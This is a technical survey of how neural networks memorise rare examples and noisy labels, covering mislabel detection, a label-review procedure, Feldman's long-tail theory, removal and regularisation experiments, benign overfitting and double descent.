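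Many of the wrongly removed images were hard ones. At 5% corruption, 53% of them were among the hardest fifth of images with the same label. This share rose to 74% at 10% corruption, then fell to 12% at 20% and almost to zero at 40%. The fall probably comes from the definition of "hard", because at 40% corruption the wrong labels take up nearly all the places in the hardest fifth. The definition also matters at low noise. At 5% corruption, the share was 18% when the hardest tenth counted as hard and 81% when the hardest 30% did. Some overlap was bound to occur because the measure of difficulty was also one of the cleaner's inputs.

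At low noise, mislabelled points can sometimes be found with few false alarms. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports near-perfect detection on MNIST with 10% wrong labels. It attributes the removal of hard but correctly labelled images to datasets where clean and mislabelled points overlap in the network's representation. Handwritten digits include fewer unusual examples than photos of animals do.

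Correctly labelled exceptions to a spurious feature are at particular risk of being mistaken for mislabelled points. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether difficulty scores pick out such exceptions, for example waterbirds photographed over land. They used average precision, which is higher when the exceptions come earlier in the ranking. On the waterbirds data, ranking by forgetting events gave an average precision of 23.9%, against 4.7% for a random order. The early error norm and the entropy of the predictions did substantially better than a random order on all five datasets. In the animal example, a developer who deleted the points with the highest scores would lose cows on sand first, and the model would rely on the background even more.

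An image's distance from its class centre in a pretrained network's representation barely distinguished the exceptions on the three more realistic datasets. Filtering by this distance is less likely to single out minority groups for deletion, but the experiment did not test whether it finds wrong labels.

### Separating hard points from wrong ones

Averaging over training discards information about the order of a network's predictions. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions match the label throughout training for easy images, match it on and off for hard but correctly labelled images, and mostly disagree with it throughout for mislabelled images. A photo whose label the network predicts every third epoch is therefore less suspicious than one whose label it never predicts, even if their average losses are equal.

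*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* identifies correct labels from trends in the model's predicted probabilities during training. On the 40% version of CIFAR-10N, some correctly labelled dogs had losses as high as those of cats labelled dog. But the probability of dog rose faster than that of any other class for the real dogs, while the probability of cat rose slightly faster than that of dog for the mislabelled cats. After every epoch, the method subtracts each other class's probability from the label's probability. It then runs a Mann–Kendall test on each series of differences, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher. If all the series tend to rise, the label is probably correct. The paper reports that this recovers correct labels that thresholds on the loss or the average margin had rejected.

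In the two-photo example, the five epochs form ten pairs. The camel's difference rises in all ten, but the mislabelled cow's also rises in eight, because memorisation eventually raises it. Over the first three epochs, the camel's difference rises in all three pairs and the cow's in only one. The test is therefore informative only in the early phase.

Another option is to add a middle category between clean and noisy. ChronoSelect, by Wang and colleagues, compresses each point's past predictions into four running averages, from the earliest epochs to the most recent. If the loss on the label does not fall from each average to the next, the point counts as noisy. If it does, the point counts as clean when two differently altered versions of the image get the same predicted class at every stage, and as a boundary point otherwise. Boundary points stay in training with a loss function that is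 less sensitive to wrong labels.

None of these remedies can show that a photo of a long-haired Highland cow is correctly labelled if it is the only one in the training set. The network leans towards "horse" in the early epochs, just as it would if someone had mislabelled a horse as a cow. The memorisation score is also high in both cases, so someone has to look at the photo. The 2025 survey by Li, Luo and colleagues criticises existing work for treating valid but unusual examples and label noise as the same thing.

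### Reviewing before deleting

A developer can combine these results in the following procedure:

1. Check about 100 randomly chosen labels in every class. This estimates each class's error rate to within a few percentage points and exposes any class whose labels are mostly wrong, where the rankings fail.
2. Train one model with a log and compute the margin of the averaged probabilities, using only the epochs before memorisation sets in.
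3. Rank the points within each class, so that a difficult class does not fill the whole list. If the background or another likely spurious feature is known, rank within those groups too.
4. Send as many points from the top of each list to review as the random check suggests are wrong. Add a few hundred random points from the rest to estimate how many errors the ranking misses.
5. Ask two people to label each photo without showing them the given label or the model's prediction.
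6. Correct the label if both choose the same different class, and keep the point if both confirm the label. Remove only the photos that people cannot identify.
7. Retrain and compare accuracy on checked held-out data, separately for each class and group.

In the 9% version of CIFAR-10N, for example, about 4,500 of the 50,000 images have wrong labels. Reviewing the 4,500 most suspicious images would find about 3,450 of these errors, and correcting them would leave about 2% of the labels wrong. The other 1,050 images reviewed have correct labels, and automatic deletion would lose them. Finding them is also useful because they include unusual examples and exceptions to shortcuts, and the developer may want to collect more like them.

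Automatic relabelling is risky because the proposed label is often wrong. In the audit by Li, Fan and colleagues, the proposed class was correct for a median of 73% of the mislabelled points, and for only 39% in one setting. If there are too many flagged points to review, the developer can check a random sample of them from each class and automatically delete flagged points only in classes where nearly all the sampled labels are wrong. To test whether any gain comes from the choice of points, the developer can train again with the same number of random points removed instead.

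## Judging whether memorising rare examples helps

After the developer has reviewed suspicious labels, the model still memorises some correctly labelled photos, such as the only one of a long-haired Highland cow. Early stopping and regularisers would make the model fit fewer of these photos. Whether that lowers accuracy depends on how often similar animals will appear in later photos, and a single photo is weak evidence about that.

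### Why a learner fits useless points too

Feldman models each class as a mixture of many kinds of example, called subpopulations. Cows differ in breed, viewpoint and surroundings, so one kind might be Highland cows seen from the side. People need not have a name for a kind, because the kinds depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare. The argument for memorisation then runs as follows:

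1. The learner does not know how common each kind is. It knows only which examples are in its training set.
2. It often cannot classify a kind correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. In a long-tailed dataset of n photos, many kinds appear exactly once. No other photo predicts the label of such a photo, so the model can fit it only by memorising it.
4. If the kind makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising the photo lowers the error on new data by about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, the gain is close to zero.
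5. The learner cannot tell from one photo how common its kind is, so it can secure the gains only by memorising the useless photos as well.

In one of Feldman's examples, a training set has 50,000 photos. Half of all data come from 25,000 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of 1/50,000. The other half come from 1.25 billion kinds so rare that a second example will practically never appear. The training set then contains about 9,200 photos that are the only example of an uncommon kind, and about 25,000 from the extremely rare kinds. Memorising the 9,200 lets the model classify about 18% of future photos, while memorising the extremely rare ones gains almost nothing. A learner given the frequencies could skip the extremely rare ones, but the training set alone doesn't distinguish the two groups, because each photo in both is the only example of its kind.

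### The cost of each unfitted point

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of unfitted photos that are the only one of their kind).

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training set:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The chance that a kind appears exactly once among n photos is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula averages α over all kinds, weighted by that chance, and the factor n cancels. Getting a kind wrong lowers the model's accuracy by that kind's whole frequency, so each unfitted photo lowers accuracy by τ₁ on average. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

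In the example with the oddities, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates it for the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training photos, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training photos are the only one of their kind. About 8% of future photos (0.47 × 17%) therefore belong to kinds with exactly one training example. If a model guesses the class of these photos from ten equally common classes, it is wrong on 90% of them, which adds about 7 percentage points of error. Even the best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, because another 17% of future photos belong to kinds that are missing from the training set, and it has to guess their class. With two classes, guessing on the kinds seen once adds about 4 points to a minimum error of about 8.5%.

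Under the same Zipf distribution, about 29% of the photos that are the only example of their kind in the training set come from kinds with a frequency of at least 0.5/n, but these photos provide about two thirds of the total gain from memorising. Most memorised photos contribute little, but the learner has to memorise them to get the remaining third.

Limiting memorisation costs more where data are scarce relative to the number of kinds. Feldman calculated the effect of keeping every memorisation score at or below 0.5 in a ten-class problem with Zipf frequencies:

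| Number of kinds | Training photos | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines 50,000 photos of cattle and 10,000 of camels, with 5,000 kinds of each, the same limit on memorisation lowers accuracy more than twice as much for camels as for cattle. Average accuracy would obscure much of this difference because most of the photos are of cattle.

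### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on some kinds having a frequency near 1/n. Feldman proves that if a dataset contains only common kinds and extremely rare ones, failing to fit the lone examples barely increases generalisation error, however many there are.

The case for memorising also depends on nothing else revealing how common a kind is or what its label is. If other photos predict a photo's label, the model can fit that photo without memorising it. A developer also often knows more than Feldman's learner. For example, a developer may know that Highland cattle are an established breed and so expect to see more of them, or recognise that a photo of a blank wall is useless.

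The bound can hold only if fitting a training photo also affects predictions on similar photos. Otherwise, anyone could alter a finished model to misclassify exactly its training photos without changing its accuracy on new ones. Feldman therefore assumes that a model's predictions on the only training photo of its kind are close to its predictions on other photos of that kind, and multiplies the added error from not fitting such photos by the strength of this link. Feldman proves that the link is strong for nearest-neighbour classifiers when the kinds are well separated, and for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training points. For neural networks, Feldman argues only that a strong link is likely.

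With label noise, the bound applies to a lone photo only if its given label is more likely to be correct than any other label. The extra error from not fitting the photo is then multiplied by the difference between the probability that the given label is correct and that of the next most likely label. If 20% of labels are replaced by a class drawn uniformly at random, this factor is 0.8, and 0.47/n becomes about 0.38/n. A learner that cannot check its labels should therefore memorise even some wrong ones. This does not apply to an ordinary cow labelled camel, because the learner can infer its true class from thousands of other photos. If people mislabel a certain kind of unusual photo more often than not, the factor is zero and the bound gives no reason to fit those labels.

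### Removing the memorised images

The theory does not determine how long the tail is in a real dataset, so Feldman and Zhang measured how much memorised images contribute to test accuracy. On ImageNet, they removed the roughly 32% of training images with estimated memorisation scores of at least 0.3 and retrained. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of randomly chosen images.

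The memorised images were therefore worth more than average, although some were mislabelled or useless. The difference of 0.8 points is small for a set of about 410,000 images, and it comes from five training runs per condition. The experiment also measures the value of the images, not of memorising them. The network learns about grass, horns and legs from a photo of a Highland cow, as well as about the photo's label, and removing the photo takes all of this away.

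### Training images that help a single test image

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that a memorised image will help the model classify test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training image on a test image as the probability that the model classifies the test image correctly when trained with the training image, minus that probability when trained without it. They estimated influence from the same runs on random subsets that gave the memorisation scores. They listed every pair of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

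| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training–test pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. In most pairs, the two images also looked alike to a person. Chance in the estimates affects which pairs pass the thresholds, but not severely. Two separate sets of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100 produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other.

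Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images therefore helped almost only with the test images in the pairs. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the removal of 32% of ImageNet, because losing information about shared patterns would have lowered accuracy on other test images too.

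Part of the effect is an artefact of how the datasets were collected. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photos taken together, and CIFAR-100 has many such images in both its training and test sets. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those were between images of similar subjects from different sources.

The number of pairs probably understates how many memorised images are useful. The ImageNet test set had 50,000 images, about one for every 26 training images, so a kind of image with a frequency of 1/n, where n is the number of training images, would have only about a 1 in 26 chance of appearing in it. Most of the useful memorised images therefore have no partner in the test set, and the experiment cannot distinguish them from useless ones.

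### Later evidence from text and sequential training

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. On every task, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy markedly more than removing random ones. They also found that the most memorised negative reviews were unusual. In the most memorised tenth, 36% of phrases were positive on average, compared with 23% across all negative reviews. A typical review in that tenth praises a film's premise before complaining about its clichés.

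Zheng and Jiang computed the scores without retraining, using influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving an example slightly less weight. They used a single language model with most of its layers frozen. The study therefore supports the removal result for text but does not test influence on individual test examples.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* studies networks that learn CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time, with a limited store of old images to keep training on. Networks forgot images with high memorisation scores faster than others. Storing images that the network had learned late, a rough sign of memorisation, improved accuracy when the store was large, but ordinary images were more important when it was small. The long-tail argument predicts this, because until the common kinds are well covered, a photo of a common kind helps with more future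 photos than a photo of a rare one.

Theoretical work also covers memorising whole examples, not just their labels. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) describes earlier proofs that, for some high-dimensional problems, an accurate learner must retain a large amount of information about a whole example, most of it irrelevant to the task. The paper aims to generalise these results because the earlier proofs were tailored to specific cases.

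### Limiting memorisation without removing images

Removal experiments cannot separate an image's value from the value of memorising it. Becker and colleagues instead kept all the images and trained the network to retain less about each one. They used their random-label head, which measures how much a network retains about individual images, as a regulariser.

The regulariser sets the head and the rest of the network against each other. The head learns to predict the random labels as usual. The layers that produce the head's input receive an additional penalty of

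−λ ln(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the head gives to the image's random label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving λ aside, the penalty is almost zero when the head has no idea of the label, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.99. Becker and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but only the version with it penalises confident predictions as they describe. The penalty does not change the head or the ordinary output layer, so the network can lower it only by removing the details that the head relies on.

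The regulariser raised a vision transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5% at the best strength, while training accuracy fell. With ten random-label heads in parallel, test accuracy reached 69.2%. When Becker and colleagues drew new random labels in every epoch, so that the head had nothing to learn, test accuracy did not improve. The gain therefore came from limiting what the network retained about individual images, not from another side effect of the penalty.

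On CIFAR-100, the same method lowered test accuracy even at small strengths. This happened with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the dataset probably explains the difference from ImageNet. Near-duplicates are part of the reason, because accuracy fell less on a version of CIFAR-100 that replaces the duplicated test images with new ones.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind. A network that cannot use details of individual images then relies on patterns that the few training images happen to share, and these may not hold for new images. They tested this in three ways:

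- **Smaller datasets.** They trained the vision transformer on subsets of ImageNet. The regulariser improved test accuracy only when the subset contained a large fraction of the images, although networks trained on smaller subsets retained more about each image.
- **Rare classes.** In ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, the regularised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Results for larger classes were mixed. This experiment used a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for the full dataset, so it does not show that a mild penalty would do the same damage.
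- **Wrong labels.** With 10% label noise on ImageNet, the regulariser lowered accuracy on the wrong training labels while accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Test accuracy improved substantially.

The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence for the benefits of memorisation than it appears. The regularised network fitted its training labels as well as before, but its test accuracy fell. This widened the gap between the two accuracies and so raised the average memorisation score. The penalty had removed image-specific detail from the final representation without preventing the network from memorising labels. The regulariser did reduce memorisation by both measures on ImageNet, where the gap narrowed.

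The network could do this because it moved some of its memorisation to earlier layers. When the penalty applied only to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, random-label accuracy fell in the last three layers but rose in layers 2 to 6. The earlier layers also became better at predicting the true class, and layers 10 and 11 outperformed the last layer on test images. Becker and colleagues think that the network converted image-specific details into class information before they reached the head. A new head trained on the frozen regularised network predicted only about 15% of the random labels, compared with about 70% without the regulariser, so the reduction in the last layer was genuine. Applying the penalty to all 12 layers lowered random-label accuracy throughout but did not improve test accuracy.

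The ImageNet gain is compatible with Feldman and Zhang's results. They found that memorised images are useful, and this experiment shows that a network can sometimes use them better when it retains less about each one. A dataset can also contain both rare kinds of example that are useful to memorise and label errors that are harmful to memorise, so memorisation can raise or lower average accuracy overall.

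### A test on your own data

If the photos have annotations finer than the class, such as breed and viewpoint, the developer can estimate before training how much memorising lone photos could help. The share of training photos whose kind appears exactly twice is a good estimate of the share of future photos whose kind will have exactly one training example. This is because setting aside one photo of such a pair leaves the other as the only one of its kind, and memorising it would help with the photo set aside. In the Zipf example this share is about 8%. If it is 0.5%, failing to memorise lone photos can lower accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on data from the same source.

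The following experiment tests whether the memorised photos help, and whether memorising them does:

1. Set aside some labelled photos from the same source before training, separately from the test set. Call them the reserve.
2. Review the labels, then collect the correctly labelled photos that the model memorises. Use no more of them than there are photos in the reserve.
3. Build two altered training sets of the original size. In one, replace the memorised photos with the same number from the reserve. In the other, replace randomly chosen photos with the same reserve photos. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) uses replacement for a similar reason: removing 10% of the data made the model worse in general, which distorted the memorisation scores.
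4. Collect a second test set of rare kinds, since an ordinary test set contains few of them. Ten photos each of 30 kinds are more informative than 100 photos each of three, because a model tends to get most photos of a kind right or most of them wrong. Exclude photos taken in the same session as any training photo.
5. Train five models on each altered set and compare their average accuracy on both test sets. If the models without the memorised photos do worse, those photos are worth more than ordinary ones.
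6. Train on the full original set with a regulariser or early stopping, at several strengths and with five models for each. Check that the gap between training and test accuracy narrows, then compare both test accuracies with those of the unregularised model. This step tests memorisation itself, because the photos stay in the training set.

Small differences in test accuracy may be due to chance. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was about 0.28 points. With five runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between mean accuracies is about 0.18 points, so a difference below about 0.4 points is not convincing.

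The two test sets may give conflicting results. Suppose a regulariser raises accuracy by 1 point on common kinds, which make up 95% of the photos the model will classify, and lowers it by 30 points on rare kinds, which make up the other 5%. Overall accuracy falls by about half a point. If rare kinds make up only 2% of the photos, overall accuracy rises by about 0.4 points, but the model still misclassifies many more Highland cows than it would without the regulariser.

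## Judging how much harm fitted wrong labels do

A model that memorises rare photos will usually memorise some wrong labels too, because no review finds every error. The harm this does varies widely. In the digit-recognition runs with 80% wrong labels, the network lost most of its test accuracy by fitting them. In other settings, models fit every wrong label and still predict almost as well as possible.

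### Five models with the same training error

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five kinds of model on an artificial two-class task. Each of the 4,096 training points has one informative number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant binary values. The true class depends on whether the number is at least 4. Labels are wrong with a probability of 20% for even numbers and 10% for odd ones, so the best possible classifier disagrees with 15% of the labels. All five models fitted 99.9% of the training labels.

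| Model | Error above the best possible (percentage points) | Expressed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 | 0.406 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 | 0.642 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 | 0.660 |

Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth model as an extreme case. For any input in the training set, it returns the stored label. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among the training points with the same informative number. About 512 points share each number, so a few wrong labels cannot change the result. The nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the most similar training point, even if that label is wrong.

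All models that fit every label store the same amount of label noise, here about 0.6 bits per label, but they differ in how much of it affects predictions on new inputs. Expressed information measures this as the entropy of the prediction for a new input over random draws of the training set. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction, and 1 bit if the two classes are predicted equally often.

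Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by the test error a model approaches as its training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if this error is the best possible, catastrophic if it is that of random guessing, and tempered if it is in between.

### How a linear model can hide noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its input features can fit noisy labels with little harm to its predictions on new data. When there are more features than training points, many sets of weights can fit the data exactly. Bartlett and colleagues studied the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

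Suppose there are 1,000 training points, one important input with variance 1, and 100,000 unimportant inputs with variance 0.0001 each. The noise then does little harm, for the following reasons:

1. The unimportant inputs of each point form a vector with a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. With so many directions available, the vectors of different points are almost perpendicular.
2. If a point's label is off by e, the model can fit it by adding e/10 times that point's vector to the weights. This barely changes its predictions for the other training points.
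3. The vector of a new point has an inner product of only about 0.03 with the stored one, because √100,000 × 0.0001 = 0.03. The stored error therefore shifts the new prediction by about 0.003e.
4. The 1,000 stored errors push in random directions and mostly cancel. Together they add about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error.

In general, fitting the noise adds about n/d of the noise variance to the test error, for n points and d unimportant inputs with equal variance. These inputs also act like a penalty on the weight of the important one, multiplying it by 1,000/(1,000 + 10), a reduction of about 1%. If their total variance were 1,000 instead of 10, the weight would shrink by half. Benign overfitting therefore needs many unimportant inputs whose total variance is small compared with n.

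Bartlett and colleagues proved this for any pattern of variances. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along perpendicular directions, and define two effective ranks of the directions after the first k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. Each of the k* large directions adds σ²/n, as in ordinary regression. The rest of the noise is spread over the remaining directions, which together add σ²n/R_{k*}. In the example, k* is 1 and R_{k*} is 100,000, which gives σ²(0.001 + 0.01) = 0.011σ².

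The conditions for benign overfitting are strict when the variances stay fixed as n grows. For example, overfitting is not benign if the variances fall as 1/k^α with α above 1. When the number of directions grows faster than n, overfitting is benign for a much wider range of variance patterns.

Fitting wrong labels also seems to do little harm in high-dimensional linear classification. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) shows that overfitting is benign under mild conditions once the dimension is large enough relative to the sample size. However, for regression that minimises other measures of weight size, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that results for Gaussian inputs can differ sharply from those for other inputs.

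### Signal strength in two-layer networks

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a small network trained by gradient descent. Each artificial input again consists of a signal patch and a noise patch. The signal is a fixed vector μ, whose sign is positive for one true class and negative for the other. The noise has d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each. A share η of the labels is flipped.

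The network's training loss comes close to zero, and its test error then depends on the ratio

n‖μ‖⁴ / (σ⁴d).

If the ratio is above a certain constant, the error on test labels as noisy as the training labels is at most η plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the ratio grows. If the ratio is below another constant, this error is at least η + 0.1.

The ratio can be derived roughly by comparing how much the signal and the stored noise change the network's score on a new input. All n training points contribute to the weights along μ, so the signal changes the score by an amount proportional to n‖μ‖². The network also stores the n training noise patches. Each overlaps with the new noise patch by about σ²√d, with a random sign, so together they add up to about σ²√(nd). Dividing the signal's effect by the noise's effect and squaring gives the ratio. Doubling the length of the signal therefore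 helps as much as having 16 times as many training points.

Higher dimension hurts here, although it helped in the linear example, because every added dimension brings the same amount of noise. The theorem also covers only low noise rates and needs d to be at least on the order of n², so that the noise patches are nearly perpendicular and the network can fit each label separately. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) had already found a similar sharp threshold in a related model without flipped labels.

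### Tempered overfitting in ordinary networks

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes an input dimension well above the number of data points. Real image sets rarely meet this condition. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 input values each.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a large convolutional network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with various shares of the labels flipped. When it fitted all the labels, its test error rose with the share of wrong labels, and larger training sets did not remove the effect. In their classification experiments, test error measured against true labels rose by roughly one percentage point for each additional point of wrong labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier behaves the same way with two classes and plenty of data. *From Tempered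 to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves a linear relationship of this kind for some networks.

Mallinar and colleagues used an approximation to estimate how much label noise increases the error of kernel regression, which describes extremely wide networks. With a common type of kernel and d-dimensional data, fitting the labels exactly adds about σ²/d to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance, however large the training set is. That is 10% of the noise variance in 10 dimensions and 1% in 100.

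Stopping training early can make overfitting nearly benign, but recent experiments suggest that this advantage disappears for some networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on images of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, with the cars labelled cat or dog at random. Small or shallow networks classified new cats and dogs worse as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper networks performed best after fitting all the random labels, and stopping earlier brought no visible gain.

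The pattern also held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gave random labels to cats and dogs, which the network had to classify, instead of cars, which were not in the test set. But the result is weaker evidence that fitting wrong labels is harmless than it looks, because it compares epochs of the same run. A network trained on correct labels throughout might have done better than it did at any of those epochs. With two classes, half of the random labels are also right by chance, so only about 10% of the training labels were wrong. It is unclear why Mallinar and colleagues' large networks did benefit from early stopping.

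Boncoraglio and Zdeborová explain how a kernel model's test error can be lowest at the last epoch. One part of the kernel learns the shared rule, and another part, of relative strength b, lets the model adjust its output for each training point separately. By the end of training, the model predicts new inputs as a linear model with a penalty of b on its weights would, so b plays the same role as the total variance of the unimportant inputs in the linear example. If b is too small, the model has to distort the shared rule to fit the random labels, and early stopping helps. If b is too large, the model improves until the end but learns the rule less well than it could. At one value in between, fitting every training label gives the lowest test error of any stopping time and any kernel in the family. It is not known how a deep network would reach this balance.

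### Double descent

As a model gets larger, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit all its training labels.

In linear regression, the harm from fitting noisy labels depends on how the number of inputs, d, compares with the number of training points, n. With n = 100 and normally distributed inputs of equal variance, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the squared error when d is clearly below n, and σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d is clearly above n.

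| Number of inputs | Error added by label noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

When the number of inputs d equals the number of training points n, only one set of weights fits the data. The training points usually vary very little in some direction, and the model needs huge weights along it to fit the errors in the labels. With many more inputs than points, many sets of weights fit the data, including small ones. Every figure in the table is multiplied by σ², so the peak at d = n grows with the label noise and vanishes without it. The table omits the error that arises because a model with more inputs than points recovers only part of the true rule.

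Adding training data can also bring a model to its peak test error. With 200 inputs, the noise adds 1.0σ² to the test error for 100 training points, 21σ² for 190 and 0.25σ² for 1,000.

Liu and Lu found double descent in networks trained on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, with three optimisers and several noise rates. Beyond the threshold, larger networks did at least as well on new pairs, although accuracy levelled off early with two of the activation functions. Networks below the threshold often predicted the true answer even for mislabelled pairs, which helps when the aim is to ignore wrong labels. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether a network is past its peak in test error. Adding weight decay to a model that fits its labels comfortably may push it back towards the threshold.

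### One regression task, three outcomes

Bayat and colleagues give an example in which only the size of the example-specific features changes. The target is a smooth function of one input plus random noise. The model also receives a list of random numbers for each training point, which have nothing to do with the target. Bayat and colleagues trained three models until the training loss was below 10⁻⁶:

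- With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴ for the random numbers, the model learned the smooth function and used the random numbers to fit the remaining noise. Its predictions jumped to the noisy target at each training point but followed the true function everywhere else.
- With a standard deviation of 10⁻³, the model relied more on the random numbers and learned the function only partly.
- With no random numbers, the model could fit the noise only by bending the function itself, and its predictions between training points were very poor.

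The order matches the linear example. Without unimportant directions, the noise distorts the shared rule, and if those directions are too strong, they replace part of it. The values 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ are specific to this task. Example-specific features can also do harm, as they did in the same paper's classification task with a spurious feature.

### A correct rule behind wrong answers

Test accuracy can understate what a network has learned. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, Liu and Lu's networks did poorly on new examples, but filtering their weights made test accuracy nearly perfect.

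For each hidden unit, the filter breaks the 113 weights for the possible answers into waves of different frequencies and finds the strongest frequency. It keeps only that frequency, both in the answer weights and in the unit's weights for the two input numbers. A network built from the discarded parts reproduced many of the wrong labels but performed poorly on new pairs.

Removing whole units helped much less, so the rule and the memorised errors were not in separate units. Liu and Lu also applied a version of the filter to a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, while test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

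In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar overlap in language models. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions that combine two facts, such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. The models fitted almost all of these wrong answers and still answered nearly all new questions correctly.

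The models still computed the correct answer to mislabelled sums before the last layer. Du and colleagues read out which first digit of the answer each layer favoured. In the second-to-last layer, it was the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised one for about 10%. In the last layer, it was the memorised digit for almost all of them.

Memorisation also depended on the steps of the correct reasoning. For the questions about two facts, Du and colleagues removed information about the intermediate person, here Adam's mentor, from the model's internal state. The model became less likely to give the memorised answer, although it could in principle have stored that answer without knowing the mentor.

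The addition models stored the errors through small changes to individual units. One unit responded strongly to sums in certain ranges. After the model memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, the unit's response to that sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its responses to other sums kept their overall pattern. This may be why the errors did so little harm to accuracy on new sums.

Du and colleagues tested noise rates of only 2% to 10% and expect generalisation to collapse at higher rates. Neither study offers an easy way to repair an image classifier. Liu and Lu's filter requires knowing the form of the rule in advance. Du and colleagues could suppress memorised answers by inserting internal values from an earlier saved copy of the model, but a developer who has that copy can use it instead.

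### What predicts the harm

The noise rate, the share of training labels that are wrong, is the best first guide to how much harm fitting them does. If a network fits every training label, its error on clean test data may come close to the noise rate. In the digit runs, the final clean test error was within six percentage points of the noise rate at every rate from 20% to 80%.

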